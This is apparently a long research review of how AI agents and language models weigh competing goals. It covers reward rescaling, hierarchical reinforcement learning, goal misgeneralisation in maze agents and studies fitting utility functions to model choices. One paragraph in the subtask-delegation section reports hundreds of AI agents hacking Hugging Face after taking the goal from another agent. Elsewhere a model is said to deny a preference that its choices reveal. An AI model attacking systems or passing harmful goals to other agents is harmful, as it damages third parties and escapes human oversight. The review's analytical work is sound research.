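For a group of two attempts, GRPO's formula is a rescaled version of range adaptation, which led people to choose badly between symbols from different pairs. The parallel is limited, because GRPO adjusts how likely the model is to produce each attempt and does not store a value for it. The parallel is a reason to doubt that the agent will have learned the intended exchange rate, but it does not show which mistake the agent will make.

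The adjusted reward also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If five attempts out of ten earn 1 point and the rest earn nothing, each success counts as +1, but if only one attempt succeeds, it counts as +3. So training reinforces a rare success on a hard task more strongly than a success on a task the agent solves half the time, even if the user values both equally.

Rescaling preserves trade-offs within a single job if the developer adds up the components first, because dividing every attempt's total by the same number leaves their order unchanged. Problems arise when the developer rescales each component before adding. Suppose one attempt fixes 6 bugs with 100 units of compute and another fixes 5 bugs with 40 units. If each bug earns 1 point and each unit of compute loses 0.1, the second attempt is better, by 1 point to −4. If the second attempt had used 99 units, the first would be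 better, by −4 to −4.9. But rescaling bugs and compute separately gives the same numbers in both cases, with the first attempt getting +1 for bugs and −1 for compute, and the second getting the reverse. Any fixed weights on those numbers therefore produce the same ranking in both cases, even though it should change. The effective exchange rate between bugs and compute depends on how much the attempts in a group happen to differ.

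### Rewards for finishing a subtask

Developers can also give the agent a separate reward for reaching each subtask's goal. This makes long jobs easier to learn because the agent gets feedback before the end. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) analyzes the possible drawbacks of this approach.

His method has a programmer divide a job into a hierarchy of subtasks, each with a condition that ends it. The programmer may also attach a pseudo-reward to each way the subtask can end, which counts only during learning. Dietterich distinguishes two standards for the result:

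- A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the highest total reward possible within the given hierarchy.
- A policy is recursively optimal if each subtask does the best it can by its own rewards, given how the subtasks below it behave.

In his example, a robot starts in the left of two rooms and has to reach a goal in the right one. Two doors connect the rooms, and the robot loses 1 point for every move. The programmer defines one subtask for leaving the left room and another for reaching the goal, and gives both doors a pseudo-reward of 0, so the robot learns to leave by the nearest door. But the best route to the goal loses another 2 points from just beyond the upper door and another 6 from just beyond the lower door.

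Suppose the robot stands two moves from the lower door and four from the upper one. The exit subtask sends it through the lower door, and the whole route takes 8 moves, when the upper door would have taken 6. The policy is optimal within each subtask, so it is recursively optimal, but it is not hierarchically optimal. The robot saves two moves in the left room but adds four in the right room, even though a move counts the same in both.

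The programmer can fix this by setting the pseudo-rewards to −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower one. The solution to the exit subtask then reflects the rest of the job, using no other information about the right-hand room. However, these numbers are hard to find. In 1995, Thomas Dean and Shieu-Hong Lin described an algorithm that guesses them, solves the subtasks, and uses the result to correct the guesses. It reaches a hierarchically optimal policy, but it has to solve all the subtasks repeatedly and may take as long as learning the job without subtasks.

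Badly chosen pseudo-rewards can reduce an agent's total reward without limit. In one of Dietterich's examples, the square just before the upper door carries a large penalty, but the programmer sets an even larger pseudo-penalty on the lower door. The robot goes through the upper door and takes the penalty, however large it is. In another, the robot can also move west, and the programmer lets the right-room subtask end when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. Unless it is already close to the goal, the robot walks back out through the nearest door, which starts the exit subtask again. It then moves back and forth between the rooms forever, completing one subtask after another.

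Dietterich still chose recursive optimality for his algorithm, because a subtask learned without regard to the rest of the job can be reused anywhere. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, describe the same dilemma. A method that ignores differences in value between a subtask's possible endings may behave badly, while a method that represents these values has to keep track of all later rewards. They argue that building the value of an ending from the Q-functions of the levels above it can often avoid both problems.

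### Adding up separately learned values

Another design gives every subtask its own learner and lets a central program choose each action. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003), each learner has its own reward function and reports its expected return for each available action. The central program adds these estimates and takes the action with the highest total. All the learners report in the same units, so one might expect the sum to produce consistent trade-offs.

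It depends on what each learner assumes about the future. Under Q-learning, a standard algorithm, a learner expects that its own favourite action will follow. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, show how this goes wrong when an agent stands between two goals. Reaching either goal ends the episode, and the agent can also wait. Say each goal is worth 1 point and γ is 0.9. The reports are:

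| Action | Learner for goal 1 | Learner for goal 2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go to goal 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go to goal 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Each learner reports 0.9 for waiting because it calculates that value as if the agent will go to that learner's goal on the next step. The agent can't go to both goals at once, but the central program adds the two reports and chooses to wait. The reports are the same on the next step, so the agent keeps waiting and never earns any reward. When the two goals are worth the same, this happens whenever γ is above 0.5.

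The learners' values assume different policies, so they don't meet the condition in the theorem about weighted sums. Another algorithm, Sarsa, avoids this mistake by calculating each learner's values from the action the whole system actually takes next. If the system keeps waiting, the values both learners report for waiting fall towards 0, and going to a goal becomes the best option. According to Russell and Zimdars, the combined system reaches a globally optimal policy if every learner uses Sarsa, but behaves suboptimally if every learner uses Q-learning.

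Laroche and colleagues prove that if every learner sees the full situation, running Sarsa in each learner is equivalent to running Q-learning on the whole agent. They cannot guarantee that the learners converge when each sees only its own part. They also describe tasks in which the waiting problem cannot arise, because no learner values any action less than losing a turn. Scheduling might be such a task if work on one job never sets another back, but finding a route is not, because a step towards one place can be a step away from another.

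In the waiting example, both goals have the same value and the learners use the same exchange rate. A common unit of reward is therefore not enough for subtasks to combine well. The learners' value estimates must also rest on the same assumption about what the agent will do next.

### Handing subtasks to other copies

An agent built on a language model can pass a subtask to another copy of the model. The copy works from written instructions and may know nothing else about the job, so its situation is much like that of Dietterich's exit subtask. If it is instructed to make all the tests pass, every way of passing them counts as equally good, even though one solution might leave too little compute for the manual and another might save data in a format that the next copy can't read.

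The instructions can serve as pseudo-rewards if they specify how much compute is worth and how each file format would affect later work. A copy with good instructions could then make the right trade-offs without seeing the other subtasks, but only if the agent in charge knows those values before the work starts.

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took part in hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Levine notes that they got this goal from another AI agent, not from any human. A goal can therefore spread between agents, but we can't tell from this incident whether the other agents would be as willing as the first to trade that goal against other things.

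If developers base every copy's reward on the finished job, the copies all share one return, although each may have difficulty learning which of its actions helped. If they base each copy's reward only on its own subtask, training pushes the group towards recursive optimality, which can fall short of the best result for the whole job.

### What pretraining leaves behind

Language models already have habits of choice before reinforcement learning begins. Pretraining penalizes a model more the lower the probability it gave to each next piece of text. A model scores best by matching the true frequencies in its training text. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, argues that even a model with the best possible score would be incoherent across contexts.

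In his theorem, two authors contribute equally to a collection of texts. One always asserts some claim and the other always denies it. Each has a favourite style but sometimes uses the other's. If the first author writes 80% of the formal texts and 20% of the casual ones, the best prediction is that a formal text will assert the claim with probability 0.8 and a casual text with probability 0.2. A model that makes these predictions gives the same claim different probabilities depending on the style of the question.

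A trader could exploit the gap with tickets that pay 1 if the claim is true. He sells the model a ticket for 0.8 in the formal style and buys one from it for 0.2 in the casual style. The payouts cancel whether or not the claim is true, so he keeps 0.6. In general, the profit equals the difference between the two probabilities. (Dragonevskiy's definitions cap the two bets together at one unit, which would halve this profit.) More data or a larger model would not close the gap, because the model already predicts the texts perfectly.

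Dragonevskiy accepts that the model has done nothing irrational, since style is evidence about who wrote a text. But he argues that someone who asks a deployed model a question chooses the style freely, and that this choice is no evidence about whether the claim is true. Pretraining cannot teach the model this, because its scoring never involves comparing answers to the same question in two styles. The theorem therefore describes a mismatch between predicting text and answering questions, which developers could correct with further training that includes this comparison.

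The paper, a single-author preprint, also reports experiments on models that are small by current standards, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The models' probabilities were close to coherent within one question format, but bets across formats and on negated claims could guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked. Training a model against a simulated trader cut the profit from negated claims about a hundredfold, but half of these runs ended in uninformative answers until Dragonevskiy added a term that rewarded accurate confidence. Some of the 7-billion-parameter model's apparent coherence came from its near-total confidence on most questions.

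The theorem is about probabilities, so preferences need a separate argument, but a similar effect is easy to imagine. If writers of formal reports tend to favour thorough work and writers of casual posts tend to favour quick work, a model that imitates both will make different choices in the two styles. Those different choices may be justified, because thorough work may be worth more in a formal report, whereas the two probabilities should both match the same truth.

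### Agents trained on one goal at a time

When an agent is trained on tasks in separate episodes, how it trades them off depends on how its training generalises. The obvious experiment is to train agents on separate goals and then make them choose between them. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) did this in a simple maze. Shah and colleagues (2022) and Langosco and colleagues (2023) had already shown that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Such an agent does well in training, but in a new environment it competently pursues a different goal, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. Brown and Young wanted to predict which goals an agent would pursue from its training history.

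Brown and Young's agents saw an 8 × 8 maze as an image and moved one square at a time. In the basic version, the maze contained one object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the object, which ended the episode, and lost 0.1 points for every other move. Brown and Young trained one agent on each of 12 goals, made from three colours and four shapes. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy further on a different red or black goal. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in total.

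The researchers then put two objects in the maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, over 100 episodes for each pair. The 24 test objects formed 276 pairs and included a colour and two shapes that had never been goals. In the basic version, the agents had never seen two objects at once during training, so they had never been rewarded for choosing one over the other.

Brown and Young tested whether a single score for each object could explain an agent's choices. They used the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players. An agent whose scores for objects A and B are V(A) and V(B) should choose A with probability

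1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(V(A) − V(B))/400))

If A's score is 100 points higher than B's, the agent should pick A about 64% of the time, and if it is 400 points higher, about 91%. The scores also imply that if an agent picks A over B three times as often as the reverse, and B over C three times as often, it should pick A over C nine times as often. No set of scores can fit an agent that usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

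For each agent, they fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest, repeating this until every pair had been held out once. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, compared with about half for guessing. The predicted frequencies were off by about 9 percentage points on average.

The 89.73% figure excludes near-ties, in which the frequencies differed by less than 10 percentage points. It also averages over nearly 300 agents, including additional ones that Brown and Young trained in mazes with a second, unrewarded object. Those agents did have practice in heading for one object and ignoring another.

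Still, most of the agents' choices fitted a consistent ranking that their reward didn't specify, since every goal earned 1 point. The ranking came from the features the network picked up most easily. Shape generally mattered more than colour, crosses mattered most, and black, the colour of the walls, mattered least. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred other crosses to other red objects. An agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

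### Earlier goals persist

Agents trained on two goals in sequence kept preferences from the first. One agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, and had also learned to value crosses. Across the two-stage agents, a feature that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than it did in comparable agents that never trained on it.

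When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more than it had after the first stage, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and each stage of training raises the current goal's value to a target. In a simplified version, all features are equally easy to learn, start at 0, and share any increase equally, and the target is 2.

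| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red cross only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the first stage raises the values of red and diamond to 1 each. The red cross therefore starts the second stage with a value of 1 because of its colour. It needs only 1 more, which red and cross share equally, so the agent learns little about crosses. It ends up valuing a red diamond at 2.5 and a red cross at 2, so in this simplified version it would prefer its old goal to the one it trained on last.

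The last two rows differ, so the order of training matters when goals share a feature. If the goals were a blue diamond and a red cross, which share no feature, all four features would end at 1 in either order. Brown and Young likewise observed strong order effects only between goals that shared a feature.

Their full model allows some features to be easier to learn than others and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. It uses 57 fitted numbers for all the agents together. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of two-stage agents far better than chance. A version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well overall, with an average error of 0.153, against 0.151 for the full model. A version that used only the last stage did clearly worse, with an error of 0.204, and random guessing had an error of 0.368. So an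 agent's whole training history matters for its choices, but the order of the stages usually makes only a small difference.

### How far the maze result extends

I would not conclude much about language-model agents from the high accuracy of the scores. If a network moves toward whichever object more closely resembles its past goals, one score per object will fit its choices almost automatically. Brown and Young consider the consistency surprising because training did not require it, but all their objects came from a small set of colours and shapes, so each new object resembled the old goals to some degree. A bug fix and a clear page of a manual share no such obvious features, and it is hard to say what would make an agent rank one above the other.

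The experiment also measured the order of the agent's preferences but not its exchange rates. Each test episode ended when the agent reached either object, so it never had to divide a budget between them. Brown and Young could have moved the preferred object further away until the agent settled for the other one, to measure how many extra moves it would make for its favorite. Repeating that in different kinds of mazes would show whether the rate stayed the same. An agent could show the consistency they found and still walk five extra squares for a cross in one maze and fifteen in another.

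Brown and Young acknowledge further limits of their study. They used one algorithm, one type of network and at most two stages of training, and they trained each agent only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance. The importance of shape over colour probably reflects the type of image-processing network they chose. A language model goes through many more stages of training, starting with pretraining on text by millions of people. Researchers also have to infer its preferences from its answers or its actions in a task.

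## Do language models' choices fit a utility function within one setting?

Within one setting, the choices of capable language models fit a utility function fairly well overall. They usually fit when the options differ clearly in value, but often depart from it when two options are close. These departures matter most for exchange rates, because an exchange rate marks the point at which a model is indifferent.

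Researchers use two main tests. In one, a model chooses between described outcomes, and the researchers fit a utility function (an "elicited utility") that reproduces its answers. In the other, the model spends a budget at several sets of prices.

### Choosing between described outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "You become a fry cook at McDonald's". They showed each model two descriptions at a time, asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the options in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. They tested 18 open and 5 proprietary models.

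The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about them all, so the researchers started with a random selection. They then added pairs whose outcomes seemed close in value or had appeared in few comparisons.

To turn the answers into utilities, they used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a normal distribution with its own mean μ and variance σ². The chance that the model picks x over y is then

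P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Suppose a kayak has a mean of 1, a horse has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(1), so the model should pick the kayak about 84% of the time. With a mean of 2 for the kayak, it should do so about 98% of the time. Larger variances bring the prediction closer to 50%.

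A program adjusts the means and variances until the predicted frequencies match the observed ones as closely as possible. The researchers then check the predictions on pairs left out of the fitting. No set of means can fit a cycle of preferences, and the same is true of the Elo scores that Brown and Young fitted to their maze agents.

The fitted utilities predicted choices better in more capable models. Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Models with higher scores also chose more decisively and produced fewer cycles. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle among three sampled outcomes was below 1%, compared with 25% for random answers, since two of the eight possible answer patterns are cycles. The researchers concluded that coherent value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

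Averaging a model's choices over both orders of each pair makes the model look more coherent than it might be in use. If a model always answers "A", it picks each outcome half the time, and the fit treats the pair as a tie. A habit of choosing by position therefore looks like indifference, which breaks no axiom. Averaging makes sense for finding out what a model values apart from this habit, but an agent at work usually sees its options in only one order.

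### Lotteries, free answers and exchange rates

The gaps between these fitted utilities come from how often a model picks one outcome over another, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's come from choices between lotteries, so the two may differ. Mazeika and colleagues therefore had models compare lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, with other outcomes. They fitted a utility to each lottery and compared it with the average utility of its prizes. The difference was smaller in more capable models.

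The same happened with uncertain events when the prompt gave no probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election roughly matched the average utility across the possible candidates.

The researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting in a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility in just over 60% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 36.6%. Fitted utility therefore often failed to predict open-ended answers, even in the largest models. This matters for agents because they mostly act without being given two options to choose from.

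To find exchange rates, they asked about different quantities of each good and fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

where N is the number of units. Two quantities of different goods are worth the same when their curves give the same utility. On this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 lives in the United States for 1 in Japan. The researchers note that the same model may deny favouring one country's people when someone asks it directly.

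Small errors in the fitted utilities can change rates like this a lot. Suppose a is 0.5 for both goods and their fitted values of b differ by 1.15. The exchange rate is then e^(1.15 ÷ 0.5), or about 10 to 1. If the true difference is 0.8, the rate is about 5 to 1. The researchers also left out goods whose utilities fitted the curve poorly, so the published rates describe the goods for which a stable rate was easiest to find.

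A utility function can also fit a model's choices on one day and imply that the model will reverse some of them later. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o $1,000 now or another sum after 1 to 60 months, its choices fitted hyperbolic discounting. A simple version of this rule divides an amount that is t months away by 1 + t. An agent using it would choose $1,000 now over $1,500 in a month, which it values at $750. It would also choose $1,500 in 13 months over $1,000 in 12, but if it applied the same rule a year later, it would reverse that choice. The researchers always offered the $1,000 immediately, so they did not test for such a reversal.

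### Spending a budget

A budget test uses a model's purchases instead of its opinions about described outcomes. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, explains how economists' tests of this kind apply to language models. If a model buys one bundle of goods when it could have afforded another, it reveals that it likes the first at least as much. Suppose it spends $20 on tea and coffee on each of two days:

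| Day | Price of tea | Price of coffee | Purchase | Cost of the other day's purchase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 4 teas, 8 coffees | $16 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 8 teas, 4 coffees | $16 |

On both Monday and Tuesday, the model could have bought the other day's bundle and kept $4, so each purchase suggests that it prefers the bundle it bought to the other one. No utility function that always favours more tea and coffee fits both purchases.

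The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out such conflicts. If a model has revealed a preference for bundle X over bundle Y, directly or through a chain of purchases, GARP requires that X was not cheaper than Y when the model bought Y. According to a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat, a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if it could have come from maximising a continuous, concave utility function that increases with the amount of every good. If a record passes, no other test of the same purchases can show that they are inconsistent with maximising utility.

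GARP gives only a pass or a fail, so economists often report Afriat's Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI), which measures how much the budgets in these comparisons must shrink to remove the conflicts. A consistent record scores 1. In the example, each $20 budget must shrink to $16, so the CCEI is 16/20, or 0.8.

The CCEI can understate a conflict because it depends on the smallest saving in the cycle. If Monday's bundle had cost $19.90 on Tuesday, the CCEI would be 0.995, even though the model could still have saved $4 on Monday. Other indices measure how much money a trader could extract from the model. In the original example, a trader could buy each bundle for $16 on the day the model chose the other one and sell it to the model for $20 on the day the model chose it.

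In an early test, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to allocate budgets in choices about risk, time, sharing with others and food. Andrews reports that the model's average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people's in comparable experiments. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and Andrews cautions that the test used only two goods and relatively few budgets. Two purchases can conflict only if the model could have afforded each of them on both occasions, so a test with few budgets has few chances to detect inconsistent choices.

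A model can also get a perfect score without much thought, by always spending half its money on each good. This rule satisfies GARP because it maximises the product of the two quantities.

Andrews suggests that tests with more goods would be more demanding. He also mentions a 2025 study by Wen in which giving models specialist roles, such as economist, substantially reduced their compliance with GARP. He knows of no revealed-preference test of whether a language model's purchases under uncertainty fit one set of probabilities and one utility function together.

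### Improving an outcome step by step

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether a model's preferences extend sensibly to new outcomes. For example, if a model prefers a flat to a kayak and a better flat to the first, it should also prefer the better flat to the kayak. A utility function fitted to a fixed list of outcomes can't show whether the model's preferences extend this way to outcomes outside the list.

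The researchers took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* that had a feature they could strengthen or weaken. For each outcome, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse versions and three better ones, which made a ladder of seven steps. Human reviewers flagged 35 ladders for revision, and GPT-5.5 checked whether the steps were in a clear order. The researchers kept 100 of the 146 ladders.

They then had each model compare every step with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, 20 times per pair, with 10 comparisons in each order. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing the seven steps' win rates against one statement. A curve counted as monotone if the win rate never fell from one step to the next. For example, a curve with win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.48, 0.75 and 0.90 is not monotone because it drops from 0.50 to 0.48.

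The table shows the share of monotone curves for the models tested with reasoning both off and on. With reasoning on, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The last two columns show how many curves had a statistically clear trend, even if they had small dips.

| Model | Monotone, reasoning off | Monotone, reasoning on | Clear trend, reasoning off | Clear trend, reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
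| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |

Across all 16 configurations, 59.5% of curves were monotone on average. But when models chose between two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. So the models could usually tell which step was better, but their choices did not always reflect this when they compared each step separately with an unrelated statement.

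In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with two gambles, people chose badly only when they made the decisions separately. An agent working through subtasks usually faces the same difficulty, because it seldom sees options from different subtasks side by side.

### How a good fit can hide reversals

These results conflict less than they seem to, because a curve is monotone only if none of its six steps is a drop. If each step independently had a 91.5% chance of rising or staying level, only about 59% of curves would be monotone, roughly the score of GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

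The number of steps explains only part of the difference. If each step had a 1% chance of a reversal, similar to the rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering*, about 94% of curves would be monotone. Much of the rest probably arises because neighbouring steps on a ladder are always similar, so a small influence from the wording can outweigh the difference in value. Many comparisons in a list of 500 varied outcomes are easy, because the list includes outcomes as different as an asteroid impact and a gift of $10.

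Also, a dip clearly shows a cycle of preferences only when the win rate drops from above 50% to below it. If one step beats the kayak 95% of the time and the next beats it 85% of the time, the curve fails the test, but the model still usually prefers both steps to the kayak. Ajayi and colleagues nonetheless describe failures of this test as intransitive preferences.

Even choices that fit a Thurstonian model perfectly can fail the test. Suppose the comparison statement has a mean utility of 0 and a variance of 0.5. A step with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5 beats it 84% of the time. If the next step has a higher mean of 1.2 but a variance of 1.5, it beats the statement only 80% of the time.

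Thurstonian fitting treats whatever the mean utilities don't explain as random variation, but most dips in the ladder study are probably not random. The researchers set each model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to 0, so a model would usually repeat its answer to the same question. A dip therefore reflects a fairly stable response to a particular pair of sentences. This makes the inconsistency more serious in one respect, because anyone who found such a pair could use it again.

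Other measures in the same study allow for local dips, and on these the models look much more orderly. The closest monotone curve, meaning one that only rises or only falls, explained 93% of the variation in win rates on average. Knowing an outcome's step also helped predict held-out choices. The gap between strict and tolerant measures was largest for the base version of GLM-4.5, which had only been pretrained. 10.1% of its curves were monotone, but the closest monotone curve explained 96% of the variation.

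The strict test can also be too lenient. A model that rejects all seven steps in favour of the comparison statement has a flat curve, which passes. These choices are coherent, because the statement may be better than every step, but they don't show how the model orders the steps. Opus 4.6 had the highest share of monotone curves, but its average curve was notably flat. Reasoning also reduced the share of curves with a clear trend for all six models in the table. Part of the apparent gain from reasoning may therefore come from models choosing the same side at every step.

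Ajayi and colleagues conclude that current models show regularities inherited from their training data rather than coherent values. They also conclude that a coherent model would keep nearly all its curves monotone. That standard seems too strict, especially without a comparison with people. The study provides stronger evidence that a model's finer trade-offs are unreliable than that it has no values.

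A study of investment choices also suggests that close comparisons are the weak point. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between assets described by their expected return and risk. Each model had to answer with a single token, the unit of text that a language model produces at each step. A model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and the scores u(A) and u(B) determine the odds of its answer:

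P(A) ÷ P(B) = e^((u(A) − u(B)) ÷ temperature)

Researchers can read an open model's scores directly to see how strongly it favours an option. The models ranked assets with almost perfect consistency and rejected clearly worse ones. But moving an option to another position, or adding a third, plainly inferior asset, changed how strongly they preferred one option to another.

At a temperature of 1, a model chooses A 88% of the time when the score gap in A's favor is 2. If a change in position reduces that gap by 1, the model still chooses A 73% of the time. But if the gap was only 0.5, the same change turns it into −0.5, and the chance of choosing A falls from 62% to 38%. The change therefore reverses choices near indifference but leaves most of the ranking intact. Because choices near indifference reveal the model's exchange rates, those rates can be unstable even when the ranking is stable.

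### Tests of the axioms and money pumps

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms separately:

- Completeness: they asked models to choose between options such as $100 today and $105 tomorrow, then swapped the order. A model failed if its choice changed or if it said it could not compare them, though it could answer "Indifferent".
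- Transitivity: they asked about every pair among three options and looked for cycles. One set compared telling a lie that saves a life, staying silent while someone dies, and telling a truth that causes a death.
- Continuity: they offered $20 for certain or a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points. A model should switch from one option to the other only once.
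- Independence: they checked whether a model's preference between two options stayed the same when they mixed both with the same third option.

Models from several families complied more often when they reasoned before answering. The researchers argue that models without reasoning often fail requirements so basic that estimating a utility function for them makes little sense. Emotional prompts, such as an instruction to act afraid, slightly reduced compliance in a reasoning model.

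The completeness test counts a choice that depends on the order of the options as a violation, whereas Thurstonian fitting treats it as close to indifference. A model that usually answers "A" regardless of the order could therefore do badly on the completeness test with little effect on its Thurstonian fit.

The continuity and independence tests mostly measure whether a model can follow an instruction consistently, not what it prefers. The researchers told the models to maximise their monetary gain, so each question had a correct answer that a model could calculate. A model that follows this instruction would never make the inconsistent pair of choices in the Allais paradox, so these tests cannot show whether it would make them when left to its own preferences.

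Intransitive choices can also cost a model money. Andrews reports that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) built money pumps from language models' cyclic preferences and Dutch books from their inconsistent probabilities. They also proposed ways to correct the models' outputs afterwards.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how much could be lost by betting on models' inconsistent probabilities. They asked 15 models for the chances that share returns would fall within various ranges. One model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but gave the combined range 0.8167 instead of their sum, 0.7833. A bettor who bought bets on the two separate ranges and sold a bet on the combined range at those prices could make a guaranteed profit of about 1.1% of the total stake.

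The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% of the stake for GPT-OSS-120B to 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. It rose when the questions included events that linked two shares, even though the researchers asked each question in a separate session. These results concern beliefs, but an agent with fixed values would still make inconsistent trade-offs if it gave the same risk different probabilities in different subtasks.

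### What reasoning changes

Reasoning seems to make a large difference to models' risky choices about money. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which models chose almost completely rationally when they reasoned step by step. Without it, their choices were noisy and sometimes did not depend on the probabilities at all.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found a similar division among 20 models, which they compared with 360 people and with an ideal agent that always maximises its expected payoff. Among the leading commercial models, reasoning models' choices correlated with the ideal agent's at 0.86 to 1, while conversational models' correlations stayed below 0.5. The order of the options and whether the amounts appeared as gains or losses barely affected reasoning models, but both affected conversational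 models strongly, and more than they affected people.

Some of the open models came in pairs that differed mainly in training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, while its mathematical version behaved like a reasoning model. Ge and colleagues suggest that training for mathematical reasoning is a key cause of the division between conversational and reasoning models.

Comparing the models with the ideal agent tests coherence only indirectly, because that agent is risk-neutral. A model that was always cautious in the same way would fit a utility function perfectly, but its choices could correlate weakly with the ideal agent's. The models' stability when the order changed is better evidence of coherence. The study also used only three basic pairs of gambles, which the researchers presented in different ways.

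Reasoning may also change which utility function fits a model. In tests by Tak and colleagues, the small model Qwen3-4B valued gambles at close to their average payoff when reasoning was on. Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models that had to answer immediately, and all were averse to risk. The studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. But if reasoning caused the difference, an agent that reasons at length in one subtask and answers immediately in another could treat the same risk differently in each.

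Reasoning helps less uniformly when the choices involve no calculation. In the ladder study, it made the GPT-5.4 models much more consistent and Nemotron-3-Super and Opus 4.6 slightly more consistent, but it made GLM-4.5 less consistent. Ajayi and colleagues found that choices about religion and personal freedom were the least ordered and that reasoning improved them little. They suggest this is because the training data contain real disagreement about these subjects. But only one of the 100 ladders was about religion and three were about personal freedom, so there is very little evidence for this explanation.

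### What scale changes

The evidence on scale is more mixed. *Utility Engineering* found that cycles and indecision declined as models' exam scores rose. Ge and colleagues found that larger open models generally behaved more like the ideal agent than smaller ones. In the study of share returns, more coherent models tended to make more accurate forecasts.

On the ladders, by contrast, GPT-5.4 Mini was more consistent than the full GPT-5.4, with or without reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B, a much less capable model, produced monotone curves 60.0% of the time without reasoning, slightly more often than GPT-5.4 did with reasoning. This may be because greater capability removes obvious errors, such as choosing almost at random, but does less to help models rank close options.

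Size is also hard to separate from training. Developers often make small models by distillation, which trains them to imitate a larger model. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation might make a model's values more coherent, though they did not test this. GLM-4.5's share of monotone curves rose from 10.1% in the base version, after pretraining, to 79.5% in the finished model without reasoning, after further training. Some of this difference may come from the method, because the researchers scored the base version by the probabilities it gave to each answer, where even a tiny dip counts as a failure.

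## Do language models keep the same preferences when the task changes?

A language model usually keeps the broad order of its preferences when the task changes, but it is less likely to keep its ranking of similar outcomes or the rate at which it trades one for another. The preferences researchers infer from its answers to choice questions also seem to have little influence on how well it does other work.

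### The same choices in five kinds of writing

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities they fitted to language models stayed consistent when the questions were translated, reworded or preceded by unrelated text. But none of these changes gave the model a different task. Trhlik and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with different tasks. They added one line before the options to say what the model was writing, and another after them to instruct it to reason within that setting. The model wrote up to 768 tokens of reasoning before choosing A or B. They tested five models, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

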